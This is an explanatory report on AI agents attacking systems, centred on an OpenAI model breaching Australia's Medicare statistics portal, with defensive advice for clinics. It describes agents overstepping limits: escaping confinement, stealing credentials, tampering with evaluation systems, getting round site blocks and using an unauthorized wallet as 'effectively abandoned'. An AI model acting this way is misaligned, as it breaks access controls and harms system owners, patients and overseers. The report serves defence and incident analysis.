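An AI agent may also steal credentials. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes two incidents on July 19 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company's systems. In one, they escaped from the computer meant to confine them. In the other, they stole the company's credentials and tampered with its cloud environment. OpenAI said the agents were targeting the automated systems that evaluated their performance, and that they didn't affect the records those systems reviewed. An agent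 that can find a password on its machine may use it without an attacker telling it to, which strengthens the case for keeping keys in a separate proxy.

### Limits set by the companies that make the models

A model's developer can reduce misuse earlier by limiting who can use the model. It can check customers' identities, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, or release its most capable models only to organizations it has approved. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026, for use in securing their software. The restriction was unrelated to health data.

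Such a barrier can still protect hospitals by keeping a strong hacking tool from some would-be attackers, but it may not last long. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations had about two months before then to fix their software. There is little public evidence about how many attackers the restriction kept out. An identity check at one company also can't cover models that anyone can download.

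Restricted release can also keep a model from people who need it for defense. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI was bringing Hugging Face into its "trusted access" program for its models as part of its response. Hugging Face would have been better off with that access before the attack.

None of this stops a thief who has a valid token, since reading charts with one takes no hacking skill. Limits on customers also don't apply to a developer's own use of its models. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health site in June was unreleased.

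### The Medicare statistics portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It has a website where anyone can produce tables of Medicare statistics without logging in. On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the site repeatedly blocked the agent, which tried other methods until it reached areas that were not open to the public.

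*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports on documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. According to these documents, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had found a flaw in the portal's public interface that let it act on the server without an account or password.

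Accounts differ on what the agent did after it accessed the Medicare portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that the information accessed included "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Albanese, citing advice from Services Australia, said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown called that claim the least supported part of the story because OpenAI's statement didn't mention it.

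In an earlier email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the model had created a small test file, read it back, and read parts of internal program files and settings. So both sides agree that the agent wrote something. The public record doesn't show whether it wrote more than one file, or how much that helped it get in. Albanese said that the matter was still under investigation.

Both sides also say they have no evidence that the agent reached personal records. OpenAI's email says the same about credentials, and adds that the model deleted nothing and set up no continuing access. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor because the data was aggregated statistics. He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outside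 agent creating a file on the server.

The damage was probably limited more by what was on the server than by any restraint on the agent's part. A statistics site doesn't need patients' records to display totals. The same flaw in a portal connected to individual charts could have caused far more damage.

### Twelve weeks before anyone told the government

The tabled documents and Albanese's account give this order of events, in Australian dates:

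| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. (June 18 in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security flaws |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security center |
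| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| September 24 | Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to eight weeks to find the incident while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, then another four weeks to write the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. OpenAI has apologized, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

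The portal's operator also seems not to have noticed the intrusion until the email arrived. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says that if a leading AI lab can't see its agent probing someone else's system as it happens, other organizations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor what their agents do.

The government's procedures were also a poor fit because, the review found, they were designed and tested for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure at first whether an incident with no malicious person behind it was anything new. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One recommendation is to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this creates no duty yet. When The Queenslander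 reported on the apology, the government had not determined who was legally responsible for the breach.

### Other agents that got past a block

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another internal model, which downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI didn't name. When the site blocked its first request, the agent found a way around the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in its written reasoning, but the agent went ahead anyway.

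In a third case, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the wallet's details were public, so anyone could steal the money, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned". An agent in a hospital could reason the same way about a password it found in a shared folder. It would be treating its ability to open something as permission to open it, even though access control is meant to distinguish the two.

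Training may encourage this. Another model graded the answers of the agent that took the hospital bed data. It marked some right and others wrong, but did not consistently object to how the agent got them. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that training before the attack on Hugging Face probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program failed to detect, which would make such cheating more likely later. His explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that agents in simulated tasks often turned to an administrator's tool after an ordinary one had failed.

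Nobody knows how often agents do this. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, a tiny number compared with the billions of runs it reviewed. But OpenAI could find only the incidents it was able to recognize, and it didn't learn of three of the four newest until two or three months after they happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalog, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Because the catalog includes only known cases, it can't be used to calculate a rate.

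The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the Medicare agent out. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI tried a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education site and failed. The research lab Transluce, which discovered the attempt, also found agents breaking some government sites' explicit usage policies. A written policy, like a line in a system prompt, works only if the agent complies.

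### Two sets of limits

In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had given its agent, a persistent model, access to the open internet and relied on it to stop when a site refused a request. The portal's ordinary blocks worked until the agent found a flaw in the same public interface.

Narrowing the agent's permissions would have helped only if they covered network access. The agent had no token for the portal's internal files, so there was no token scope to narrow. Even a list of permitted destinations might not have kept it away, because a public statistics site is a sensible place to send an agent researching health spending. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring for misbehavior to all of that activity. A company whose agent has to search the web can't block internet access in the same way.

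A clinic both runs its own agents and has a patient portal that strangers' agents can reach. Least privilege for the referral agent does not protect the portal from a stranger's agent, so the portal has to withstand software that will keep trying every possible way in. The Australian review recommends reducing outdated technology and exposing fewer systems to the internet, and the government has begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. For the same reason, a clinic's booking page should run on a server that holds no charts.

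### Making a refusal final

A clinic can decide in code what happens after one of its own agents is refused. The program around the model should distinguish between a server that is down and one that has refused the request. If the server is down, it makes sense to try again. If the server has refused, the program can pause the task and ask the doctor, so that the model cannot look for another route.

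Without a pause after a refusal, it is hard to say which other ways of getting the data are acceptable. Suppose the record server refuses to give the referral agent the medication list. The agent could read the drugs named in the latest note, which it has permission to open, as a sensible assistant would. It could also ask another agent for the list or search the clinic's mail for an old copy. Either of these would defeat the purpose of the refusal, even though each call might pass its own check.

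The record server can also count refusals and suspend an agent's token after a handful. A receptionist who mistypes a number may get two or three refusals in a morning, while an agent probing for a gap could get hundreds in a few minutes. Suspension would have little effect on legitimate work if the agent's permissions were right, but they are often wrong, as Progent's failures on AgentDyn's long tasks showed. With permissions like those, a limit of one refusal would stop much of the clinic's legitimate work.

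A reasonable compromise is to base the number of refusals allowed before suspending the token on what the agent asked for. A request for the same patient's allergy list can wait for the doctor's answer while the agent continues with the rest of the letter. A request for a different patient's chart, or for the settings that define the agent's own permissions, should suspend the token the first time.
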